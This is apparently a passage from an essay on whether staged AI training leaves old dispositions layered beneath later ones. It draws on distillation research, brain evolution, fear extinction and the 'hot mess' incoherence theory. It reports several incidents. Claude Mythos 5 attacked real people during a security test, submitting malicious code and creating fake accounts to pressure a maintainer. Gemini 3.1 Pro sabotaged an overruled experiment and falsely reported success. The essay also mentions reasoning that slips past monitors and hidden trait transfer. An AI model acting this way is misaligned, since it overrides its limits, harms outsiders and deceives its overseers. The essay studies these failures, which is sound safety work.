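Even when both differed, far more students beat all the controls than expected by chance, but the gains were usually small. Sharing only the random starting weights clearly helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Sharing the finished pretrained model mattered most in both families. A successor that starts from its teacher's checkpoint should therefore be more likely to pick up hidden traits than one trained from scratch, although trillions of tokens of further training might reduce the difference.

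Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia. Only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo, so the rest of the sequence mattered more there.

Nief and colleagues doubt that models reliably inherit traits through this effect. In their tests, it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training.

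LoRA isn't essential, though. Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a stronger version of the method, which adds a bias directly to the teacher's activations, doesn't need LoRA. This version can pass on specific phrases as well as single-word preferences. So Nief and colleagues' title is too strong, but their results are a good reason not to assume that a student will inherit every quirk of its teacher.

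A teacher's behaviour doesn't fully predict what it will pass on, either. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used written documents to train teachers to favour bears. The students then wrote ordinary text, and the teachers supplied probabilities for each next token. When the statements about bears came at the start of each training document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the preference.

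Companies use a similar method. For K3, Moonshot trained nine specialised teachers and distilled them into one model, which learned from the teachers' judgements of its own output. Hidden traits could spread this way, especially if the teachers and student share a base. But that would mix traits among versions of K3 and wouldn't necessarily pass on any from K2.

### Do old dispositions accumulate?

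A new model can build on its predecessor by starting from a copy of its weights, as K2.5 did with K2 and Composer 2 did with K2.5. But each step added a lot of training. K2.5 roughly doubled the pretraining tokens, and Cursor estimates that its own training took about three times as much compute as the Kimi base. Since later training can change all the weights, this is closer to repeatedly rebuilding the model than to adding thin layers over an unchanged core.

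Cursor's researchers have evidence that earlier training affects later stages. They gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned more reward after reinforcement learning. During Composer 2's own reinforcement learning, its best result over several attempts improved along with its average, so the training seemed to do more than make the model more reliable at what it could already do. These results concern coding ability and don't show whether Composer 2 inherited any unwanted disposition from K2.

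A model trained from random weights keeps no part of the old network and has to learn everything afresh. Cursor started again this way within months of releasing Composer 2. A developer can still carry over training data, coding tasks and methods, even from competitors. K3's attention design and its way of balancing its experts, for instance, build on DeepSeek's work.

Training a new model from scratch doesn't necessarily remove a bad disposition, because the new model can learn it again from similar data, as Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments suggest. Two generations could therefore share a flaw even if they share no weights. To show that a flaw came from copied weights, researchers would need to compare the newer model with one trained from scratch on the same data.

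## How far does the comparison with brain evolution hold?

The layering argument uses brain evolution to explain why old dispositions would survive in a model whose weights go through repeated rounds of training. This explanation requires that old parts of the brain stayed much as they were while evolution added new ones, and that the old and new parts push behaviour in different directions. It also requires that whatever kept the old parts in place operates when a company trains a model.

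### How brains changed

In the popular picture of brain evolution, a reptile's brain lies at the core, an emotional mammalian brain surrounds it, and a reasoning cortex covers both. The neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed this picture into the theory of the triune brain. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) point out in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* that neurobiologists rejected the idea long ago, although psychology textbooks still teach it. All vertebrates have structures related to the human cortex, and all mammals have a prefrontal cortex, the region associated with planning.

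Evolution mostly produced new circuits by modifying old ones. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, gives the example of the tectum, a part of the midbrain that uses vision to direct movement. In early ancestors of vertebrates, it made the animal swim away when a shadow fell on it. Later, the front of the tectum developed into a circuit whose outputs crossed to the other side of the body, so that the animal turned towards things. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago, have both circuits. Small objects trigger approach, and large looming ones trigger escape. Old and new circuits with opposite effects can therefore work in the same animal without conflict, because what it sees determines which one acts.

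According to Cisek, almost all the basic pieces of the mammalian brain existed half a billion years ago, and the cortex is an enormous expansion of one of them. Lampreys have a three-layered cortex, and *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* suggests that the six-layered human cortex may be an elaboration of something similar. The cerebellum also grew. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) found that mammals and birds have far more neurons than reptiles in both the cerebellum and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex.

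The brain also can't be neatly divided into old and new areas. *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022) compared neurons from the bearded dragon, an Australian lizard, with those of mice, and found both ancient and newer types in most areas. The researchers profiled more than 280,000 cells and identified 233 types of neuron, according to the Max Planck Society's *Dragons and brain evolution*.

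Some new brain parts began as copies of older ones. *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition* explains that when a circuit is duplicated, the copy is freer to change because the original still does its job. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* that early duplications of the entire genome helped brain cells diversify, partly because the gene copies divided the original gene's work between them. Duplication resembles upcycling, where identical experts gradually become different, more than fine-tuning, which normally keeps the number of weights the same.

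Neuroscientists still see some hierarchy in the brain. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that evolution elaborated existing circuits and added new ones, and that many ancient circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem remain essential. The cortex controls movement indirectly, through these older centres. In UC Davis' *Evolutionary Thinking*, the neuroscientist Sherman says of this process that "you add things on, but you don't throw away the old stuff".

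The corrected account of brain evolution resembles fine-tuning more closely than the popular one does. Ward and colleagues, for instance, found that later training connected an existing direction in a model's activations to a new behaviour, backtracking. But this doesn't help the layering argument much. Ancient circuits survive in the brain largely because they are still needed for functions such as moving the limbs. By analogy, a model should keep its grammar and general knowledge, which every later stage relies on, but this gives no reason to expect it to keep a disposition that later training penalises.

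### Differences between evolution and training

According to Cisek, evolution is so conservative because each change has to be possible in the existing animal and mustn't disrupt later steps in its development. Changes to early development usually disrupt those steps, which is why the embryos of different species often look alike. Joint optimisation doesn't protect early learning in this way. Each training step can change the weights that hold the oldest learning, along with whatever depends on them. Catastrophic forgetting shows how completely these changes can overwrite old learning.

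Even so, a gradient can reach an old disposition without eliminating it. Suppose a toy model's tendency to give harmful answers in a chat is *w* + *c*. The weight *w* is active in every format, while *c* is active only in chats. After pretraining, *w* is 1 and *c* is 0. Safety training then uses only chats and reduces the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + c)^2$$

The slope is *w* + *c* for both weights, so they fall at the same rate until their sum reaches zero, at *w* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.5. The model now behaves perfectly in chats, and the loss gives training no reason to change anything else. In any other format, where *c* plays no part, half the old tendency is still there. If the training covers *n* formats equally, each with its own weight, the general weight ends at

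$$w = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With nine formats, only a tenth of the old tendency remains.

Joint optimisation is therefore unlikely to leave the older part untouched, but it can leave it weakened, with a newer part counteracting it. How much of the older part remains depends on how varied the later training is. Real networks are vastly more complicated, but the toy model fits Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that Claude 4 models misbehaved when using tools because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat.

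Another difference is that every ancestor of a living animal had to live long enough to reproduce, whereas a checkpoint can be useless and still lead to a good model. Lee and colleagues used this when they made unlearning last longer by damaging a model and then repairing it. So developers don't have to build by adding layers, although they often stay close to the model they have. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that works, and reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes a penalty for moving far from it.

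Developers can also mix data from different stages. Ettinger and colleagues put assistant-like material into Olmo 3's midtraining, and Minder and colleagues preserved resistance to jailbreaks by mixing a little safety data into later training. When all the data is mixed together, it is hard to tell which learning is the older layer. Developers can also change the pretraining text and start again, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered out biology relevant to weapons. Evolution has no equivalent to starting again, which is probably the best reason to doubt that AI training must build up in layers.

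Cost is the main obstacle, since a company that has paid for a large pretraining run has good reason to keep reusing it. Pretraining text can also be mixed into later training. InstructGPT's objective included a term for predicting such text, which would tend to preserve old dispositions along with old knowledge.

Copying weights changes how accretion would happen in AI, but it doesn't clearly make accretion more or less likely overall. Each animal grows a new brain from the instructions in its genome, and most of what its parents learned dies with them. A model that starts from an earlier checkpoint receives everything in the old weights, including learned habits. This may favour accretion, because a series of such models could accumulate dispositions in a way that genetic inheritance can't, though loss of plasticity may limit how long the series can usefully continue. On the other hand,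 a checkpoint doesn't have to repeat its earlier development, so a developer can change its oldest features without disrupting the stages that followed.

### Drives and rewards

The popular comparison treats the base model as a set of old drives and post-training as newer self-control. The order of learning is a problem for this comparison. Hunger and fear evolved long ago, and each person acquires most of their knowledge after birth. A language model first acquires knowledge and learns to imitate people, and is trained with rewards only afterward.

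A theory of the brain by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes the difference clearer. According to the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, produces little of use at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It supplies innate reflexes and the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns, such as rewards for food, warmth, play and company.

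The steering subsystem can't contain concepts like "respected scientist", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors link such concepts to innate reactions. Each learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem. A baby laughs at tickling because it detects a little danger while it is basically safe. Over the years, an assessor for laughter could learn to connect that reaction to jokes and awkward conversations.

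There is some evidence for this division. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a complicated set of innate instructions would require them. But the theory's details are far from established. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, as would people who describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the cortex useful behaviours from the start.

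If Byrnes is right, the usual analogy is nearly backwards, because the drives train the cortex rather than the cortex being a late restraint on them. In the theory, evolution is more like an engineer writing a reward function than a first stage of training. Cisek also places the hypothalamus at the top of the hierarchy, as the controller of the animal's general state, with the cortex developing from a region concerned with finding food.

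This difference affects whether old dispositions would keep reasserting themselves. Cisek describes hunger as part of a feedback loop, in which a shortage of nutrients motivates eating and eating removes the shortage. The shortage then returns, so a dieter has to resist the same drive every day. A finished language model has no obvious equivalent. The program that calculated its training rewards isn't part of the model, and nothing renews a pretrained tendency while the model is answering users. Such a tendency can persist in the weights, but it wouldn't grow stronger the longer it was resisted, as hunger does.

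A base model can still have dispositions, because when it generates text by predicting what a person would write next, it writes like that person. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in biology works this way, including how people imitate one another. What survives from pretraining would then be a repertoire of imitated behaviour, closer to the persona selection model's cast of characters than to a set of ancient drives. That greatly changes the accretion claim but doesn't refute it.

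Byrnes argues that language models' capabilities come overwhelmingly from imitation and warns against applying lessons from them to systems that learn like brains. Large reinforcement learning runs have made this contrast less sharp, but they still start with a model that has already learned to write and reason from human text.

### Pope's case against the analogy

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people shouldn't draw lessons for AI from human evolution at all. The essay mainly disputes the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did over a very short span of evolutionary time, while the methods for controlling these systems fail.

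In human evolution, brains learn during each lifetime while natural selection slowly changes the genes that build them. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Genetic evolution makes one step in that time, and most of what the brain learned was originally lost at death. Once culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. On this account, human abilities took off because culture eased this bottleneck. Ordinary AI training doesn't delete the learner after each step of an outer process, so it has no comparable bottleneck to remove.

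A related argument is that evolution shaped people to spread their genes, yet modern people pursue many other things, so a trained AI may also depart from its training goal. Pope replies that modern and ancient people's brains learned from different experiences, so they are more like two training runs than one model before and after release. The example therefore gives little evidence about whether an old disposition would still show after later training.

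These arguments aren't directly about accretion, but Pope's general rule applies to it. If a known mechanism produced a result in evolution, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, the result shouldn't be used as evidence about AI, or even as an illustration. AI development has neither the need for every intermediate to survive nor the constraints of embryonic development, so by this rule, accretion that resulted from them in brains isn't evidence about AI.

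Pope's premise that companies train each new AI from scratch has become less accurate. Moonshot built K2.5 from K2's weights, and Cursor built Composer 2 from K2.5. This reuse makes it easier for dispositions to pass between models. It barely weakens the argument about sudden jumps, because reusing one pretraining run reduces the work on the next by perhaps a factor of two, nowhere near a factor of a billion.

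Another reply is that some of the relevant mechanisms carry over. Like evolution, gradient descent makes small changes to what already exists, and some old structure lasts because later behaviour depends on it. He and Cao showed this dependence when they transplanted stretch factors from a differently pretrained model and a mathematics score fell to zero. Pope's rule permits such comparisons. But once researchers can test the mechanism in a network, the evolutionary example adds little evidence. It may still help them choose experiments, so banning it even as an illustration seems too strict.

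The objection also depends on how companies train models today. Byrnes expects future systems to learn continually and to have an explicit reward function, much as brains do in his theory. If developers build such systems, the brain will be a better guide to them than it is to current language models. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime more informative about AI than evolution is, but only because he finds evolution so uninformative.

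### Reflexes that return after injury

Neurology has clear cases of newer systems holding back older ones. The British neurologist John Hughlings Jackson (1835–1911) adopted the philosopher Herbert Spencer's idea that the nervous system evolved by adding one level over another. Wiest (2012), in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, describes Jackson's view that higher centres inhibit lower ones, so an injury to a higher centre can take away an ability and also release an older response. Jackson called this reversal of evolution "dissolution".

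The grasp reflex, in which a newborn's hand closes around whatever touches its palm, is a good example. It disappears as the brain matures but sometimes returns in adults with frontal lobe damage. *The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants* takes this as a sign that such reflexes are "only inhibited, and not lost". Babies born without cerebral hemispheres also have the reflex. In one adult whose reflex had returned after a brain injury, the response took 40 milliseconds, too little time for the signal to travel through the cerebral hemispheres. The circuit is in the spinal cord and was still there after the reflex disappeared.

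Brain damage can release more than reflexes. Wiest describes patients with frontal damage who pick up and use any object in front of them, even after the examiner asks them to stop.

The closest parallels in AI are experiments that remove something from a model without training it further. Jain and colleagues restored a counting ability by deleting a few neurons, and Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusals by suppressing one direction in the model's activations. Further fine-tuning is a weaker parallel because it can teach a new behaviour as well as release one the model already had.

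Neurologists have a similar difficulty. Some people develop spasticity, an abnormal stiffness of the muscles, after a stroke or spinal injury. *Involvement of the reticulospinal tract in the pathogenesis of spasticity after stroke* (Lee-Hotta, 2026) notes that it appears days to weeks after the injury. Researchers think it comes from harmful changes as the nervous system reorganises, although it might look like the release of an older reflex. Old reflexes also aren't always a sign of damage. *Evaluating Primitive Reflexes in Early Childhood as a Potential Biomarker* cites work that found the palmomental reflex, a twitch of the chin when someone strokes the palm, in 6% to 27% of adults aged 20 to 50 and in 28% to 60% of people over 60.

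The grasp reflex shows that later control can leave an older response intact. But the spinal cord and the frontal lobes are physically separate, so an injury to one can spare the other. Ponkshe and colleagues found no comparable separation in the weights of language models. The comparison therefore works best for particular behaviours that depend on a small, separable control, and is much less convincing for a model's dispositions as a whole.

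### Fears that return

Studies of learned fear are a better match for fine-tuning, because the same brain learns one thing and then another. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone before a mild shock and learns to freeze at the sound. It then hears the tone repeatedly without a shock until it stops freezing, a process called extinction. The psychologist Mark Bouton showed that the fear often returns when extinction takes place in a second box and the rat then goes back to the first. Fear can also return after a delay, or after a shock without the tone. Bouton concluded that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place and adds new learning that depends heavily on context.

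The toy model with weights *w* and *c* behaves similarly. A standard theory of conditioning, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, uses essentially the same rule. All the cues present share one prediction error, and the strength of each changes in proportion to it. Under that rule, the box where extinction takes place becomes a signal of safety, so the tone keeps some of its old strength.

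Bouton proposed that the context helps determine which of two memories the animal retrieves. His own experiments generally didn't find that the box worked as a simple safety signal. His proposal is closer to what Dubiński and colleagues saw in language models, where misaligned behaviour that was almost absent from ordinary conversation returned when a prompt resembled the training data. In both cases, the old behaviour would seem to have gone if it were tested in the setting where the later training took place.

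Bouton also argued that what an animal learns second about a cue is usually more tied to context than what it learns first. If the same holds for language models, safety training would transfer to new situations less well than the dispositions it was meant to replace, because it came later. This would give the layering argument a mechanism that does not depend on evolution. Researchers could test this by teaching models two opposite behaviours, in both orders, and then changing the format of the prompt. Ji and colleagues trained models on positive and negative film reviews in both orders and found rebound each way, but they tested the effect of further training, not of a change in context.

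## Does training in stages make an AI's goals less coherent?

According to the layering argument, a trained AI may work against itself if old dispositions survive beneath later training. Its coherence would then be low, meaning that its actions wouldn't serve one consistent set of goals. But dispositions can survive without conflicting, as a lamprey's circuits for approach and escape do. Training in stages could plausibly produce a bundle of tendencies, a single character, or an agent with aims of its own.

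### Three possible outcomes

The AI could end up with several tendencies, with the context determining which one it acts on. Each stage trains the model on particular kinds of situation, so what it learns there may apply mainly to similar situations. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained behaved this way, giving misaligned answers mostly when a prompt resembled the training data. Without any inner struggle, such an AI could act completely consistently in each context and still pursue incompatible goals across contexts.

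An AI trained in stages could also have one integrated character. Every stage normally adjusts the same weights, and one set of traits that explains all the training may be easier for a network to learn than a separate rule for each situation. The persona selection model makes a similar prediction about the Assistant. An integrated character can still be unreliable, just as a person can be unreliable without being several agents.

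The trained model could also be a coherent agent whose aims differ from the ones it displays. The best argument for this concerns long reinforcement learning on extended tasks, where even a slight tendency to get sidetracked at each step can ruin the whole task. Rewarding success therefore strongly discourages anything that interrupts the work, and enough of this training might merge earlier tendencies into a consistent pursuit of results. The model could keep its helpful manner, because other training still rewards that, while its actions increasingly served whatever earned reward. The rapid growth of post-training makes this argument more important than it was a few years ago.

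The argument has two gaps, though. Training on many tasks could teach a model to persist at whatever task it has, without giving it any goal that lasts from one task to the next. Reinforcement learning also removes only the inconsistencies that lower reward. A tendency that never shows up during the training tasks doesn't lower reward, so reinforcement learning could make a model very coherent within a task but leave its tendencies inconsistent across contexts.

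### The hot mess theory

A different argument is that advanced AI will be incoherent however developers train it. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, the idea that the more intelligent an entity is, the less its behaviour serves any single goal. For evidence, Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of scientists to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

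The raters disagreed a lot about coherence, and may have been judging how simple an entity's goals are. A thermostat has one obvious goal and a large company has many, but the company is far better at achieving its goals.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

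$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average. Its average squared error is also 9, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4. Variance is therefore 4 of its total error of 13, so its incoherence is about 0.31. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

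They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, and this was the clearest result. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample.

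Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into halves with longer and shorter reasoning. Accuracy was about the same in both, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Critics replied that this still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can.

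Model size had less consistent effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The experiments suggest that making models larger won't reliably remove the random part of their errors, but they don't establish the hot mess theory's general claim that intelligence lowers coherence.

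Hägele and colleagues tested goal pursuit directly by training small networks to imitate an optimisation program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This may not count against long training producing a coherent agent, because the networks learned by predicting the program's next step from correct positions. They got no reward for reaching the target and no practice at recovering from their own mistakes, which are the main things that reinforcement learning on long tasks provides.

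Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost no such systems happen to optimise a fixed goal. That is true, but every other useful property is also rare among such systems, including the ability to write grammatical English. Models have those properties because developers train for them. The argument therefore shows that coherent goal pursuit takes work to produce, and companies are putting a lot of effort into making models finish long tasks.

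### What the incoherence score leaves out

Critics of the paper gave the example of a nearly faultless model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. Its incoherence is

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{(10^{-6})^2 + 10^{-3}} \approx 0.999999999$$

So a model that rarely errs can score near the maximum for incoherence, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores zero. The researchers replied that they were asking what a model's failures look like, not how common they are. They would also prefer the nearly faultless model, since its rare failures wouldn't add up to a consistent plan. They now call the quantity error-incoherence, a better name.

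Even with that name, the score is easy to overinterpret. Bias on a science question usually means that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, not that it has a different goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. They also say that coherent pursuit of a badly chosen goal remains a problem if developers trained the model towards that goal by mistake. They worry that this kind of error would come to dominate as models improve and other kinds shrink.

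The paper's main limitation for the layering argument is that it measures variance in errors, not conflict between training stages. It doesn't compare models before and after a stage or trace any error to what a stage taught. A model with different tendencies in different settings could still score zero, because the score compares repeated attempts at the same task. For example, a model might always refuse a harmful request in a chat but always carry it out as an agent, and its behaviour wouldn't vary within either setting.

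### A model that acted against its own judgement

More direct evidence comes from a security test that went wrong in July 2026. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

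Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The AISI researchers took one of these summaries from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 facts indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it about the situation.

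With about four added facts, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

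These results also show how little the hot mess score has to do with this kind of inconsistency. If a model attacks in a proportion *p* of its runs and should never attack, the squared-error version of the formula gives

$$\text{error} = p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{incoherence} = 1 - p$$

With the 16 facts, *p* was 1, so the attacks scored 0 for incoherence. With the explicit ban, *p* fell to 0.12 and the score rose to 0.88. By this measure, the ban made Mythos 5's errors much more incoherent, although it also made the model much safer. The calculation doesn't include the contradiction between what the model said and what it did.

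On a layered reading, conversational safety training taught Mythos 5 to recognise harm and say so, reinforcement learning taught it to get tasks done, and the situation determined which tendency it followed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something close to this, that its alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Kutasov and colleagues explained the Claude 4 models' blackmail in a similar way.

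But a strong tendency to finish the task more likely came from reinforcement learning, which is among the last stages, than from pretraining. If so, the model learned it at about the same time as the restraint it overcame, or later. That doesn't quite fit the layering argument, in which something from pretraining breaks through a later restraint.

The behaviour can also be explained without layers, as a bad habit of a single system. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that would let it continue. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for instance, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant,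 though many human programmers have such files. As a run went on, it also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence hadn't changed. If separate tendencies governed its answers and its actions, it is harder to explain why the task would have distorted its answers too.

Another, more mundane explanation is that the model often didn't consider the matter until someone asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. This probably explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because in some runs a model considered the harm and carried on, and Mythos 5 occasionally ignored a direct instruction.

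I slightly favor the non-layered reading for Mythos 5, mainly because the same bias appeared in its answers and its actions. But Järviniemi and colleagues had no detailed information about its training, so their evidence about causes is indirect. A better test would compare checkpoints from before and after the reinforcement learning on long tasks. If the gap between words and actions appeared only in the later checkpoint, the reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. Adding safety examples set in long tasks would then show whether the gap came from a lack of such examples in training.

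The behaviour recurred across a set of 100 other simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% to 8%, and Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in 1% or less. Anthropic's newer models did this much less often than Mythos 5, but they also showed more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, which makes their lower rates hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because it usually stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated.

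### Is there a hidden agent?

Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't look much like the third outcome, a coherent agent that conceals its aims. An agent protecting a secret plan would have good reason to claim the maintainer was simulated, but Mythos 5 often admitted that the attack would hurt a real person. An explicit ban also stopped it most of the time. It pursued the task much too single-mindedly, but AISI had given it that task.

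*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match. In one of its simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works at an AI company on an experiment that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Messages in the simulated workplace show that Gemini has objected and that the project's leader has overruled it. In one run, Gemini put a file of zeros in place of the real data so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the leader asked specific questions.

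Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of those. The other 11 models had 20 runs each, and only one of those runs, by Kimi K2.6, involved hidden interference. Several models often intervened but reported it to the team.

Gemini can therefore pursue an aim against instructions over several steps while giving a false account of its work, which is coherent enough to do damage. But this behavior is weak evidence of a lasting hidden goal, because the simulated messages supplied the objection and Gemini may have been continuing the role they gave it. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for such failures and had refined this scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which expressed suspicion in 12 of the 20 runs that it was being tested. To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to see a model pursue the same aim in many unrelated settings that don't suggest it.

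### Training that doesn't carry over

People who train these models also report that good behaviour can fail to carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, stated in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

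On the layered reading, alignment training covers a few situations, and dispositions from earlier training still govern the rest. This fits the first outcome, a bundle of tendencies, and the toy model of safety training on a single format. On the non-layered reading, narrow training produces narrow learning, whatever the model learned before. A model trained to be cruel in one context might also stay kind elsewhere, and the narrowness of the training could explain this without assuming that kindness was an older layer.

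Lindsey's statement is an informed summary from people who can see inside the models and their training, but it isn't a measurement, and it doesn't show which of these readings is right. Poor generalisation also can't be a fixed rule, since training on Kutasov and colleagues' conversations about ethical dilemmas improved Claude's behaviour well beyond that subject. Whether training generalises poorly seems to depend heavily on its content, which people who make the layering argument tend to overlook.

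### What follows for risk

Incoherence offers some protection against an AI that pursues a wrong goal for a long time. If a harmful plan takes 20 steps and the AI has an 80% chance of sticking with it at each one, it will complete the plan about 1% of the time. This is why Hägele and colleagues expect some future failures to look more like industrial accidents than a takeover, and recommend more work on badly chosen training goals.

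The same unreliability affects good behaviour. If a model has a 1% chance of doing something harmful on each task, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 tasks. Some harms take only one action, such as deleting a company's records or publishing malicious code. An AI that is incoherent overall can also pursue one course of action long enough to be dangerous, as Mythos 5 did.

These calculations assume that failures happen independently, but failures that depend on context don't, and they remove much of the protection. If a situation brings out a harmful tendency, every copy of the model in that situation may act on it for as long as the situation lasts. A bundle of tendencies could therefore produce many similar failures at once without an overall goal.

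Averaging several answers reduces random error but not bias. In the example with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1, while the squared bias stays at 9. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with one of OpenAI's models, but they note that averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone. It also doesn't remove a tendency that appears in every attempt. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs with the 16 facts in place, so taking the majority decision from those runs would still have led to an attack.

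Asking a model what it would do, or whether an action is wrong, is a poor safety test for the same reason. Baines and colleagues' model endorsed its charter's rules in conversation but broke them when carrying out tasks, and Mythos 5 could identify the harm in an attack that it then carried out. Developers need to test models on long tasks like the ones they will be used for, although the results are harder to trust if the models recognise that they are being tested.

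Reading a model's reasoning helps less if the reasoning is distorted. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's finding that in a similar incident, one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning had justified its actions. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning to monitor.
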